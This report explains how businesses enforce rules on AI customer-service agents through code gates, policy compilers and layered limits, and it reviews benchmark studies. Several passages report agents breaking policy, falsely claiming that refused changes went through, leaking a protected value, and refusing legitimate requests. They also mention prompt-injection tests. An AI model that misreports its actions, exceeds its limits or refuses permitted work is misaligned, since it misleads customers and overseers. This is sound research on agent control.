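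Whether to let an agent act while the check is down depends on the action. During a ten-minute outage, the retailer loses little by letting the agent look up delivery dates, provided that the lookup tool itself limits access to the shopper's own orders. But unchecked refunds could cost the retailer far more than delaying refunds for ten minutes.

### Delay and records

Fixed rules add almost no delay. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that developers typically see decisions in under a millisecond, and Microsoft says its toolkit's engine takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. These figures exclude the time needed to reach a gateway over the network. Temporal rules can take longer as a session's history grows. To limit the delay from checks on prompts, TrueFoundry can start the model's work before the check finishes and cancel that work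 if the check fails.

A log of decisions lets the retailer investigate a disputed refund and see whether a rule blocks too much. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the service logs every enforcement decision. The service also has a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have decided without blocking anything. The retailer could run a new $300 limit in this mode for a week and count the honest shoppers it would have turned away. Switching a rule already in use to log-only mode is risky because it removes the rule's protection.

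Blocking and reporting can fail separately. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if a business hasn't connected a particular component, Defender still blocks suspicious calls by Copilot Studio agents, but the alerts don't appear in the security portal. The retailer might then learn of an attack only when shoppers complain about blocked messages.

Records are also weaker evidence if someone can change them unnoticed. The Agent Governance Toolkit links its records cryptographically, so altering an old one leaves a detectable break. Siddique describes using the records to reconstruct which rules the engine checked before an action and what the outcome was. If a data source is missing, the toolkit produces a partial account and scores its completeness.

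A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also contains shoppers' names, orders and complaints, so the retailer has to decide who may read it and when to delete it. If the retailer deletes records before the period for disputing a refund ends, it will have nothing to check a late complaint against.

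## How do a business's own rules become enforceable, and what if layers conflict?

A retailer's refund policy usually starts as a document for its staff. When an agent takes over the work, parts of that document become instructions in a prompt, settings on the platform, conditions on tool calls, or code. Platforms use overlapping names for these forms, and a business that picks the wrong form can end up with a rule that looks enforced but isn't.

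### Which forms can stop a refund

Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, separates three forms in its guide *Safety and guardrails*. "Limitations" guide the model, for example by telling it to avoid financial advice. "Guardrails" check the text of messages and replies for problems such as abuse or personal data. "Constraints" test business rules while the agent runs and block the operation if the test fails. The $500 limit belongs in a constraint, which Kore.ai's *Memory and constraints* contrasts with "suggestions to the model". The retailer might write:

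```
- REQUIRE refund_amount < 500 BEFORE calling issue_refund
  ON_FAIL: ESCALATE
```

If the amount is $500 or more, the refund doesn't run and the conversation goes to a person.

Small mistakes can remove this protection. With `WARN` in place of `REQUIRE`, the platform logs the breach and lets the refund continue. `BEFORE` works only with a named tool or with "returning results", so a rule that ends `BEFORE paying the shopper` has no effect when the agent runs. A heading such as `pre_refund` can group rules but doesn't limit when they apply. The rule also reads a stored variable. An older Kore.ai guide, *Safety & Guardrails*, suggests checking the variable's name if a constraint never triggers, and whether the agent has collected the value yet if a constraint always blocks.

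A business's settings can matter as much as its rules. In the same guide, a business can cap its daily spending on content checks. Once the agent reaches the cap, the platform falls back to pattern matching, so the checks that need a model stop on the days when the agent is busiest.

Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes default protections that a business can relax or switch off one by one. If the business writes its own rule in plain language, the rule's effect depends on where it is placed. In the agent's instructions, it only influences the model. As a guardrail, it can trigger a fixed reply or hand the conversation to another agent, though a model presumably still determines whether the guardrail is triggered.

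Google Cloud's supervisor agents can be blocking or non-blocking. A non-blocking supervisor assesses the agent's work while the agent continues, so the assessment may come too late to stop a payment. One of the two available supervisors checks for poor audio, and the other checks for tool calls that the agent should have made but didn't. The second might detect that an agent promised a refund and never issued it, but neither checks whether a refund is too large.

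Blocking one action does not ensure that another happens. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* explains that a business can hide actions from an agent until a user has verified their identity, but the agent may then choose actions that need no verification. To guarantee the identity check, the business has to write a transition in code that leaves the model no choice.

### From a sentence to a Cedar rule

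Suppose the retailer asks AWS's model to draft a Cedar rule from the sentence "Gold and Platinum customers may get refunds of up to $1,000."

The administrator first has to word the rule precisely. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* calls for a sentence that identifies who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. A condition such as "when the amount is reasonable" can't be translated into a policy, so it needs a specific limit, such as "when the amount is less than $10,000." The retailer's sentence is specific enough but could still be mistranslated, because AWS lists "and" among the words for conditions that must all be true, while in everyday English "Gold and Platinum customers" means customers of either kind.

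The software then uses the agent's tool descriptions to build a schema, which lists each tool and its arguments. The model drafts a rule, and AWS checks the draft against the schema. If the draft refers to `total` when the refund tool has only `refundAmount`, it fails this check.

A draft that passes goes to Cedar Analysis, which turns the rule into a formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make the formula true. One of AWS's own examples contains the error that the retailer's sentence invites:

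tier = Gold **and** tier = Platinum **and** amount ≤ 1,000

No customer has two tiers, so no request can satisfy the formula. The solver proves this without trying customers one by one, and the system reports that the rule can never allow a request. If the tiers are joined with "or" instead, a Gold customer asking for $300 satisfies the formula.

The solver can also find the opposite error, a rule that allows everything, by looking for a request the rule would not allow and finding none. In another AWS example, a discount applies if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 items, or comes from a Platinum customer. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the rule always allows the discount.

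One sensible-looking rule can also cancel another. In an AWS example, a `permit` allows Gold customers' refunds under $100, and a `forbid` blocks Gold and Platinum customers' refunds under $500. A refund goes through only if the `permit` matches and the `forbid` doesn't, so a Gold customer's refund would have to be both under $100 and at least $500. Whoever wrote the `forbid` may have meant to block refunds *over* $500. The solver can't determine that, but it can report that the `permit` has no effect.

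If a draft contains errors, the system returns them to the model, which tries again. When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the analysis runs on the whole set. By default, AWS refuses to create a rule that has any findings against it, but a setting lets the author ignore all findings. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* advises reviewing generated rules and testing them in log-only mode before using them on real requests.

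When the analysis compares two versions of a policy, it covers every possible request, which no list of test cases can do. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing site where users may see their own photos and other people's public ones. To tidy up this rule, a developer splits it into three, the last of which forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. AWS has proved that its translation from Cedar to formulas is correct, so a reported difference is always real.

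Cedar Analysis can't check Dogwood's temporal rules, so they get less scrutiny. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a separate process for them, in which software splits a document into individual rules, sets aside those it can't express, drafts the rest, and checks that each draft is well formed and uses names that exist.

It sets aside rules such as "deny wire transfers on weekends", because Dogwood can't express days of the week, and instructions to redact text, because the engine can only allow or deny a call. It also sets aside a duty to act in the customer's best interest, because that doesn't specify an action. The retailer's rule that a complaint must be credible would probably fail for a similar reason. Setting such rules aside is safer than forcing a translation, since a draft could pass every check and still enforce the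 wrong thing.

Wording matters even more for rules about sequences of actions. "No more than three refunds an hour" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each shopper or each order, or whether a refused attempt counts. Each reading can be translated into a valid enforceable rule.

### How well does automatic translation work?

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a model turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Their compiler has four stages:

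1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and chooses which tools the rule should guard. It does this five times, and only rules that win a majority vote survive.
3. Ordinary code looks for rules that cannot work, and repairs or rejects them.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

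People still do much of the preparation. They wrote the list of 34 conditions for three kinds of business and the code to evaluate each one. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the user approved something.

The third stage was essential. One retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could have gone further. For an airline, the model produced a rule that would have required the customer's approval before the agent checked a flight's status.

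Such structural faults affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate trial with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

Yu and colleagues merged duplicates, which reduced 79 candidate rules to 10 for the airline policy and 53 to 5 for the retail policy. The resulting rules did not cover either policy in full, since the model found candidates in only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. Of the calls that a hand-written set of rules would refuse, the compiled rules refused 97.4% for airline and 80.5% for retail.

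The gate was tested on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent was Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, with the written policy in its prompt.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

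The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, so part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. It still completed at least as many tasks as before, because the benchmark already counts many forbidden changes as failures. The retail agent was almost as active as before. Just over half of its remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of these clauses governs which card a refund may go to, so this gate would let a refund agent send the correct amount to a card the clause forbids.

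A rule can also be too strict for the work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, Yu and colleagues wrote their own policies, which mostly limited the agent to acting on people, accounts or addresses the user had named. In banking, these policies stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In a workplace messaging system, ordinary success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the agent often has to act on names and links it finds by reading. A refund agent is closer to the banking case, since it usually deals with an order the shopper has identified.

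### What the business meant

AWS acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant." A solver can't check a rule against the retailer's intention, because it can only compare one formula with another. For example, an AWS sample rule wrongly rejects a refund of exactly $500, but it contradicts nothing and would pass every check.

In a worse case from the NOMOS experiments, a telecom company's policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests *while a bill was overdue*, the only time when the agent should send one. The tool and the condition existed, so the rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. In runs that ended successfully, the rule would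 have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

Replay is good at catching rules that refuse too much, but a rule that is too weak refuses nothing and so appears to work perfectly.

Comparing the rule with a human's version may not reveal the mistake either. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on the tool that changes flights, but an airline agent also uses that tool to upgrade a passenger's cabin, which another part of the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the two sets matched. Yu and colleagues found the wrongful refusals only after a second model compared the refused calls with the full policy and they checked the ones it flagged against the records.

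Sometimes the policy itself is unclear. The airline's agents must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, but it is unclear whether one "yes" to a list of three changes covers all three. No check of the formal rule can settle which reading the airline intended. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the ungated agent's changes broke a rule, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covers the list.

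A correct translation can also go wrong when someone adds another rule. In AWS's bank example, the policy allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the software turns this into a `permit` with both conditions. A call needs only one matching `permit`, so if the bank later adds a rule that lets managers refund up to $5,000, a manager's refund at midnight will go through. The two rules don't contradict each other, but the new one has no condition about hours. Following AWS's advice to use `forbid` for restrictions that nobody may override would prevent this, but whoever translates the policy has to realise that "only" was meant that strictly.

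The practical remedy is to write down expected answers separately from the rule. For a related product, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes attaching tests to a policy, each with an expected result. Someone who handles refunds could list a dozen cases before seeing the code, including a refund of exactly $500 and one requested on the ninetieth day. A failed case would reveal a misunderstanding, but only in situations someone thought to include.

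### When two layers set different limits

Suppose the platform limits refunds to $300 and the retailer limits them to $500. How the layers combine determines what happens to a $400 refund.

If every layer must give permission, the lower limit always wins:

limit = min(platform's limit, retailer's limit)

If the platform's limit is a ceiling, the retailer can lower it but can't raise it, and the $400 refund fails. If it is a default, it applies only until the retailer chooses another figure, and the refund goes through.

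| Retailer's own limit | Limit if both layers must agree | Limit if the platform's $300 is a default |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $300 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $300 | $500 |

The two schemes differ only when the retailer wants a looser limit than the platform initially set. A platform can also combine them, with a default of $300 and a ceiling of $1,000. A retailer that asked for $1,500 would then get $1,000.

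Real products use both cumulative restrictions and defaults that can be changed. On Kore.ai, policies for a whole project apply in addition to those of a single agent, so each adds restrictions. But only one project policy can be active at a time, so a retailer that activates a second one to add a single rule switches off everything in the first. Google Cloud's built-in guardrails are defaults, as are most of the behaviours in OpenAI's Model Spec.

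To enforce a refund ceiling in Cedar, a platform must write a `forbid` for refunds of $300 or more and keep it where the retailer's administrators can't edit it. A `permit` for refunds under $300 isn't enough. If the retailer adds a `permit` for refunds under $500 to the same policy set, the $400 refund passes, because Cedar needs only one matching `permit` to allow it.

Ceilings suit rules that protect people outside the business, such as the one that keeps the agent out of other shoppers' records. A refund limit mostly protects the retailer's own money, so the platform has little reason to impose more than a default. The same is true of the 90-day window and the agent's tone. Some rules might need both a default and a ceiling. For example, a limit on how many messages an agent may send each minute protects the retailer from a large bill and also keeps one business from slowing down the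 service for everyone else.

One limitation of requiring every layer's permission is that layers can only restrict what the agent does. If the law entitles a shopper to a $700 refund, no combination of permissions will make the agent pay it. The model can also decline to propose a refund that both the platform and the retailer allow. A member of staff still has to handle both cases.

Conflicts can also cause the agent to give shoppers wrong information. If its prompt mentions the retailer's $500 limit but the platform enforces a $300 limit, the agent may promise a shopper $400 and then be unable to pay it. The retailer could avoid this by putting the enforced limit in the prompt.

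### Rules that go out of date

When the retailer shortens its refund window from 90 days to 60, it may update the prompt but not the gate. The gate will then still allow a refund on day 75, and only the model's reading of the prompt can prevent it. If the retailer updates only the gate, the agent will tell shoppers on day 75 that they qualify, and the gate will then block their refunds.

The platform can't detect either mistake by itself, because both windows are valid rules. Someone at the retailer has to know that the policy changed and find every copy of it. AWS's Dogwood tool and NOMOS make the search easier by keeping each formal rule with the sentence it came from. For temporary changes, such as a longer window over Christmas, the rule's author can include an end date, since Dogwood can compare the current time with a fixed date.

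Rules also break when the software around them changes. Dogwood's developers warn, according to InfoQ, that the names of tools and fields must stay consistent. If an engineer renames the refund tool's `amount` argument, a rule that reads `amount` may stop working. The platform can catch this because it has both the rules and the current list of tools. NOMOS repeats some of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, but it checks arguments only when it first compiles the rules, so it could miss this change.

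In NOMOS, when a fact needed to check a rule is missing, a rule that requires something blocks the call, but a rule that forbids something lets it through. The second outcome is harder to notice.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Staff often apply a policy more generously than it is written. They might routinely refund loyal customers on day 95, or accept a return without a receipt from someone they recognise. A compiler that works from the written policy will leave out these exceptions, so the agent will seem stricter than the people it replaced.

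The staff know about the exceptions, although their managers may not. The retailer could find them by running the new rule over last year's refunds and examining those it would have blocked. A cluster just after day 90 would suggest a habit. Past refunds also include mistakes and favours, so the cluster wouldn't show whether the habit was right. A manager has to decide which exceptions to keep.

If the manager keeps one but can't define it precisely, the rule can require a person's approval in those cases. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* describes such a setup, where fixed conditions on a tool determine when a person must step in.

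The retailer would have to fit such a rule into its existing ones. In AWS's bank example, a rule forbids refunds over $500 unless a supervisor has approved them. Approval lifts that prohibition without granting permission, so if the retailer's only `permit` covers refunds under $500, a $620 refund will still fail after the supervisor approves it. The retailer needs a second `permit` for larger refunds, which the approval rule would restrict to those a supervisor has approved.

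### Businesses that need opposite rules

In AWS's example, a bank rejects any dispute filing that contains a Social Security number. A payroll company on the same platform might run an agent whose forms require one. If the platform imposed the bank's rule on everyone, the payroll agent couldn't complete its forms.

Neither business can normally see the other's rules, so the platform's operator is best placed to spot the conflict. It might notice that one group of customers keeps asking for an exemption, or that the same rule blocks a large share of one customer's ordinary work. The operator can then turn the rule into a default, or let each business set its own. Kore.ai's policies can apply to a whole project or to one agent, so a single company can also set different rules for its payroll and customer service agents.

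The operator shouldn't settle every conflict this way. If a marketing firm wanted its agent to read the order histories of another business's shoppers, a setting that allowed it would remove the protection those shoppers rely on. The operator would have to refuse, even if it lost the firm as a customer.

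## What changes when a rule moves from the prompt into code?

Code that refuses a $700 refund protects the retailer's money, but it might also make the agent worse at its job. Several research teams have tested this by running the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the policy only in its prompt and once with code that also checks each tool call. In these experiments, the policy usually stays in the prompt and the code repeats part of it, so the rule is copied rather than moved.

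A policy in the prompt can prevent most forbidden tool calls, even without enforcement in code. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to draw it into forbidden calls, such as a transfer above a limit. Without the policy, the agent made a forbidden call in over 98% of these tests. With the policy in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15%, but it also turned down about 9% of legitimate requests. A gate in code can stop the remaining forbidden calls, but it can't prevent the wrongful refusals.

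### A simulated service desk

Most of the evidence comes from a benchmark that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). In each test, a language model plays a customer with a scripted problem and talks to an agent that has a written policy, a database and a set of tools. The airline version has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations, and its agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. The benchmark also has a retail version and a telecom version. In the telecom version, the customer has tools too, such as the airplane mode switch on a simulated phone.

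Some of the airline's tools will carry out changes that its policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a reservation exists but not whether the customer may cancel it. In the airline and retail versions, the score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the one a correct agent would have left. A forbidden cancellation therefore fails the task, even if the conversation went smoothly. In some tasks the right outcome is to change nothing, so a gate can raise the score just by blocking a wrong change.

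Agents often make changes that their policy forbids. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examines published airline runs by four models from 2025, in which 227 of 894 changes (25%) broke the policy.

The simulated customers also make errors. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% in retail, with critical errors at 12%. The scores are therefore better for comparing two versions of one agent than for predicting how it would do with real shoppers.

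### Four gates for an airline

In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), Reddy, Challaram and Basu added gates to the airline agent and tested it mainly with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model. In 78% of the model's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. They call these failures silent. A refund on a 120-day-old order would also be a silent failure if the refund function didn't check dates, because it would look like any other successful refund.

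The team wrote four gates as short Python functions that read the database before a change takes effect:

- A cancellation must be eligible under the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change must follow the customer's allowance.
- The number of passengers on a booking can't change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

If a gate refuses a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason. The gates fail open if they crash.

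GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Its success rate rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them. The team repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task and found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, which the team had tested the gates on from the start, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

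The agent also became more consistent. It succeeded on all five trials in 26.0% of tasks with gates, compared with 8.0% without them. Most of the improvement was in the 26 tasks where a gate refused something at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate takes the facts from the database, not from the customer. Firmer wording in the prompt would not have helped, because the model was wrong about the facts, not the rule. It might have helped with the other failures, but Reddy and colleagues did not test a stronger prompt, or a step in which the model reviews its own plan.

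With the gates, the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, also rose, from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from only one test, with five trials per task, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates refused calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model apparently still proposed forbidden changes, although some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

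### When the gate is wrong

A gate's precision is the share of its refusals that are correct. Reddy and colleagues measured it by comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, and the gate on passenger numbers in all nine. The gate that requires reading first was right in 70 of 90. The baggage gate was right in only two of 42, so it blocked 40 changes that the airline should have made.

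Because the gates are deterministic, the baggage gate would repeat these mistakes every time.

Precision also doesn't account for the violations a gate misses. Since there are only 50 tasks, many of the cancellation gate's 161 refusals must be repeats of the same few situations.

The team attributes nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. When they removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any other gate raised it. But the drop was only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12.4, so the attribution is less certain than it sounds.

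Gates added little where the tools already blocked forbidden changes. The retail version's cancellation tool, for instance, checks that an order is still pending and that the reason is valid. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. A bug also made the gates reject corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. If the retailer's refund function already enforces the $500 limit, repeating the check in a gateway may be a useful backup, but it is unlikely to make the agent more successful.

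### A blocked violation is not a finished task

In another airline task, a gate blocked the agent's call, and the agent kept trying and failed all five runs. The gate prevented the forbidden change each time, but the customer's problem remained unsolved.

Even strong models can respond badly when a system refuses a change they try to make. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026 on a commercial product that simulates a company's business systems. In most tasks, a gateway refuses every change and tells the agent that nothing has changed. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the agent told a customer or colleague that a refused change had gone through.

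On the six tasks about refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra had violations in none of its 18 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 12. These tasks also test for unsupported promises and false claims to have passed a request to the finance department, so not every violation followed a refusal. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks involving confidential fields and misleading documents, with violations in 12 of 36 runs, compared with three for Claude Opus 5.5.

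The retailer could prevent some false claims about refunds by having ordinary code write the confirmation once the payment has gone through.

A low violation rate can also mean that an agent does very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest rates in the benchmark, 23%, but did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. In another 64, it broke no rule but didn't do what the user needed.

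### LEANGUARD

In *LEANGUARD* (November 2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues wrote rules for all three τ²-bench businesses in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them, resulting in 45 rules in 583 lines.

Like rules in AWS's Dogwood, LEANGUARD's rules can permit or forbid a call and can refer to earlier events. If information that a rule needs is missing, LEANGUARD blocks the call. The team proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. This proof excludes bugs in how the program evaluates the rules, but the rules themselves could still be wrong.

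The team tested five open Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. The agents carried out no forbidden calls with LEANGUARD, compared with at least 33 without it, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number without LEANGUARD may be higher, because the team couldn't check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each change.

This "none" shows only that no call got past the check. It doesn't show that the agents kept to the written policy, because the same rules determine which calls may run and which count as violations. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the result "holds by construction". If the retailer's administrator types a limit of 5,000 instead of 500, the gate will allow a $700 refund, and a test that uses the same rule will count the refund as compliant.

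The team also had a language model check each conversation for breaches of the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5% when LEANGUARD was running and gave reasons for its refusals. This judge was also one of the five models under test, and it made mistakes. In 18 cases it objected to switching on roaming, although records showed the customer's line was abroad. Other flags revealed real gaps in the rules, which didn't stop agents from handing customers over to staff too early. Yu and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by scoring the NOMOS gate against a separate, hand-written set of rules, and violations did not fall to zero in that test.

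The number of refused calls can overstate how much harm a guardrail prevents. LEANGUARD refused 1,702 calls, but most of them would probably have done no harm. When agents ran without it, they made several hundred calls that the rules would have refused, and only 33 of these changed any data. Many were attempts by the telecom agent to use tools on the customer's phone, which it could not access.

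### Telling the agent why

Sankar and colleagues tested two kinds of refusal. The first was only a notice to the agent that the call had not run. The second named the broken rule and included a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when refusals came without reasons. With reasons, it fell to 70.9%, a drop that chance could explain. Reasons also reduced refused calls from 983 to 719, because agents were less likely to repeat a call that had just failed.

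The clearest benefit of giving reasons for refusals was in recovery, where the agent supplied whatever was missing and then completed the action. Agents recovered 48 of 526 refused actions (9.1%) when the refusal included a reason, compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) when it did not. Both rates are low partly because agents should never have attempted many of the refused actions. The agents solved about three quarters of the conversations in which they recovered, with either kind of refusal.

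The effect on overall success is less clear. Four of the five models did better with reasons than with bare refusals, but the largest did worse, scoring 71.2% with reasons and 75.9% with bare refusals. The reasons can't explain most of that gap. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only with bare refusals, it was never refused anything when set up to receive reasons, so it never saw one.

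Reddy and colleagues gave reasons with every refusal, so some of their gain may have come from the explanations rather than the blocking.

LEANGUARD's overall drop in success came entirely from retail, where success fell by 7.9 points even with reasons. Success rose by 2.4 points for the airline and 2.5 for telecom. This fits the finding that gates help little where tools already make their own checks. One retail rule was also stricter than the benchmark's policy. It let the agent modify each order only once and refused 158 calls. A retailer whose rule is stricter than necessary may lose sales or goodwill without preventing any real violation.

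A refusal could also include a correction. After the experiment, the team had a program search for a permitted version of each of 252 calls that LEANGUARD had refused because of a wrong argument. It found one for 88, usually in a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never saw the corrections, so it isn't known how much they would have helped.

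### Other models and other work

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Carnegie Mellon University in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. With the policy only in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one code-enforceable rule in 52% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. When code enforced those rules, the figure was zero for both models, again because the code blocks such violations. The success rate rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT-5 as a voice assistant in a car, it rose from 59% to 72%, which was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals with an explanation stop an agent from finishing with the wrong result and help it find a permitted alternative.

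*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the refund agent. A simulated shopper returned an order paid for by credit card and demanded the refund through PayPal. The store's policy, which was in the prompt, allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send the money to PayPal. When the rule was in code, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

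On ordinary retail tasks, that model kept to the policy in 93.0% of conversations without enforcement in code and 100% with it. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. Enforcement made a much bigger difference in 17 retail tests where the shopper wanted something forbidden. The model kept to the policy in only 23.5% of those tests without it, and in all of them with it. Kamath and colleagues enforce rules while the model is still writing a tool call, which adds far more delay than simpler gates do. With an open Qwen model, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

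Enforcing a rule in code can reduce the share of requests an agent fulfils far more when the code withholds information that the agent would otherwise use. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a control made by their company, Redpanda, that blocks forbidden calls and removes protected data from tool results. Four models worked on simulated support and project records. With rules only in the prompt, 57.6% of trials exposed protected data or completed a forbidden change, compared with 0.2% with the control. The share of trials in which the agent fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

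Some of the lost work relied on methods the agents should not have used. When Millstone and colleagues counted only trials that did the permitted work without a leak, success rose by 21.8 points. Even with the control, an agent in four trials worked out a protected value it had never received and put it in its answer.

The studies define violations and success differently, so each row of the table compares an agent only with itself. The result before each arrow is with rules in the prompt alone, and the result after it is with rules in both prompt and code.

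| Study | Model | Task | Violations | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline | No overall rate | 29.6% → 42.0% | One gate wrong in 40 of 42 refusals |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | No overall rate | 61.2% → 71.6% | Three tasks with refusals went worse |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | Airline, retail, telecom | At least 33 calls → 0, by construction | 72.7% → 70.9% with reasons, 68.9% without | Retail success down 7.9 points with reasons |
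| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Airline | 20% of tasks → 0, by construction | 68% → 70% | Extra arguments for 6 of 16 tools |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail, ordinary shoppers | 7.0% of conversations → 0 | 76.5% → 80.5%, within policy | 44% more time per task, measured on a Qwen model |
| Millstone and colleagues | Four models | Support and project records | 57.6% of trials → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% | Fewer requests fulfilled, but more without a leak |

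## Which rules can fixed code not decide, and can other models or people decide them?

The experiments with gates could test only rules that somebody had written as code. The retailer's rule that goodwill refunds go only to credible complaints is hard to write that way. A gate can check whether $700 is more than $500, but it has no fixed standard for judging whether a customer's story about a cracked kettle is credible. Other rules are hard to write as code because no single action breaks them.

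### Rules with a moment of breach

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never refund $500 or more" is a safety property, because the breach happens when the money leaves. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the mechanism only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

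The rule "every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never declare a breach. However long a shopper has waited, the answer may still come. Schneider points out that a monitor can declare a breach if the rule sets a deadline, such as 24 hours. A gate still can't write the answer, so the retailer would need other code to find complaints nearing the deadline and pass them to staff.

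Rules against leaking information fail for another reason. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether someone else has bought a certain gift. If it answers "no" when they haven't and "I can't discuss that" when they have, the second answer reveals the purchase, but only to someone who knows the agent would otherwise have said "no". A monitor checks only the actual conversation, so it can't compare the two answers. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, and a stricter rule can also block harmless behaviour.

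*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible, so the gate has to decide before each action takes effect. Ray wants the gate to block every breach without ever interfering with an agent that follows the rule. A gate that decides by fixed rules can do both only if the rule it enforces is a safety property and the gate can remember enough to recognise which sequences of actions are still permitted.

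Spending caps meet both conditions. Ray's example is an assistant that may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a total for each recipient and allows a transfer if

already sent today + proposed amount ≤ cap

Everything in the formula comes from earlier transfers, the proposed call and a trusted clock.

A gate can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes the payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. A retailer can often avoid this problem by changing the process. For example, the refund code could record each refund as pending and pay it only once a confirmation exists. The rule then becomes "No payout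 without a confirmation on file," which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

Software can enforce some rules that it can't check for mistakes. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Caps on totals that only grow avoid this problem, as long as each test compares one total with a fixed number.

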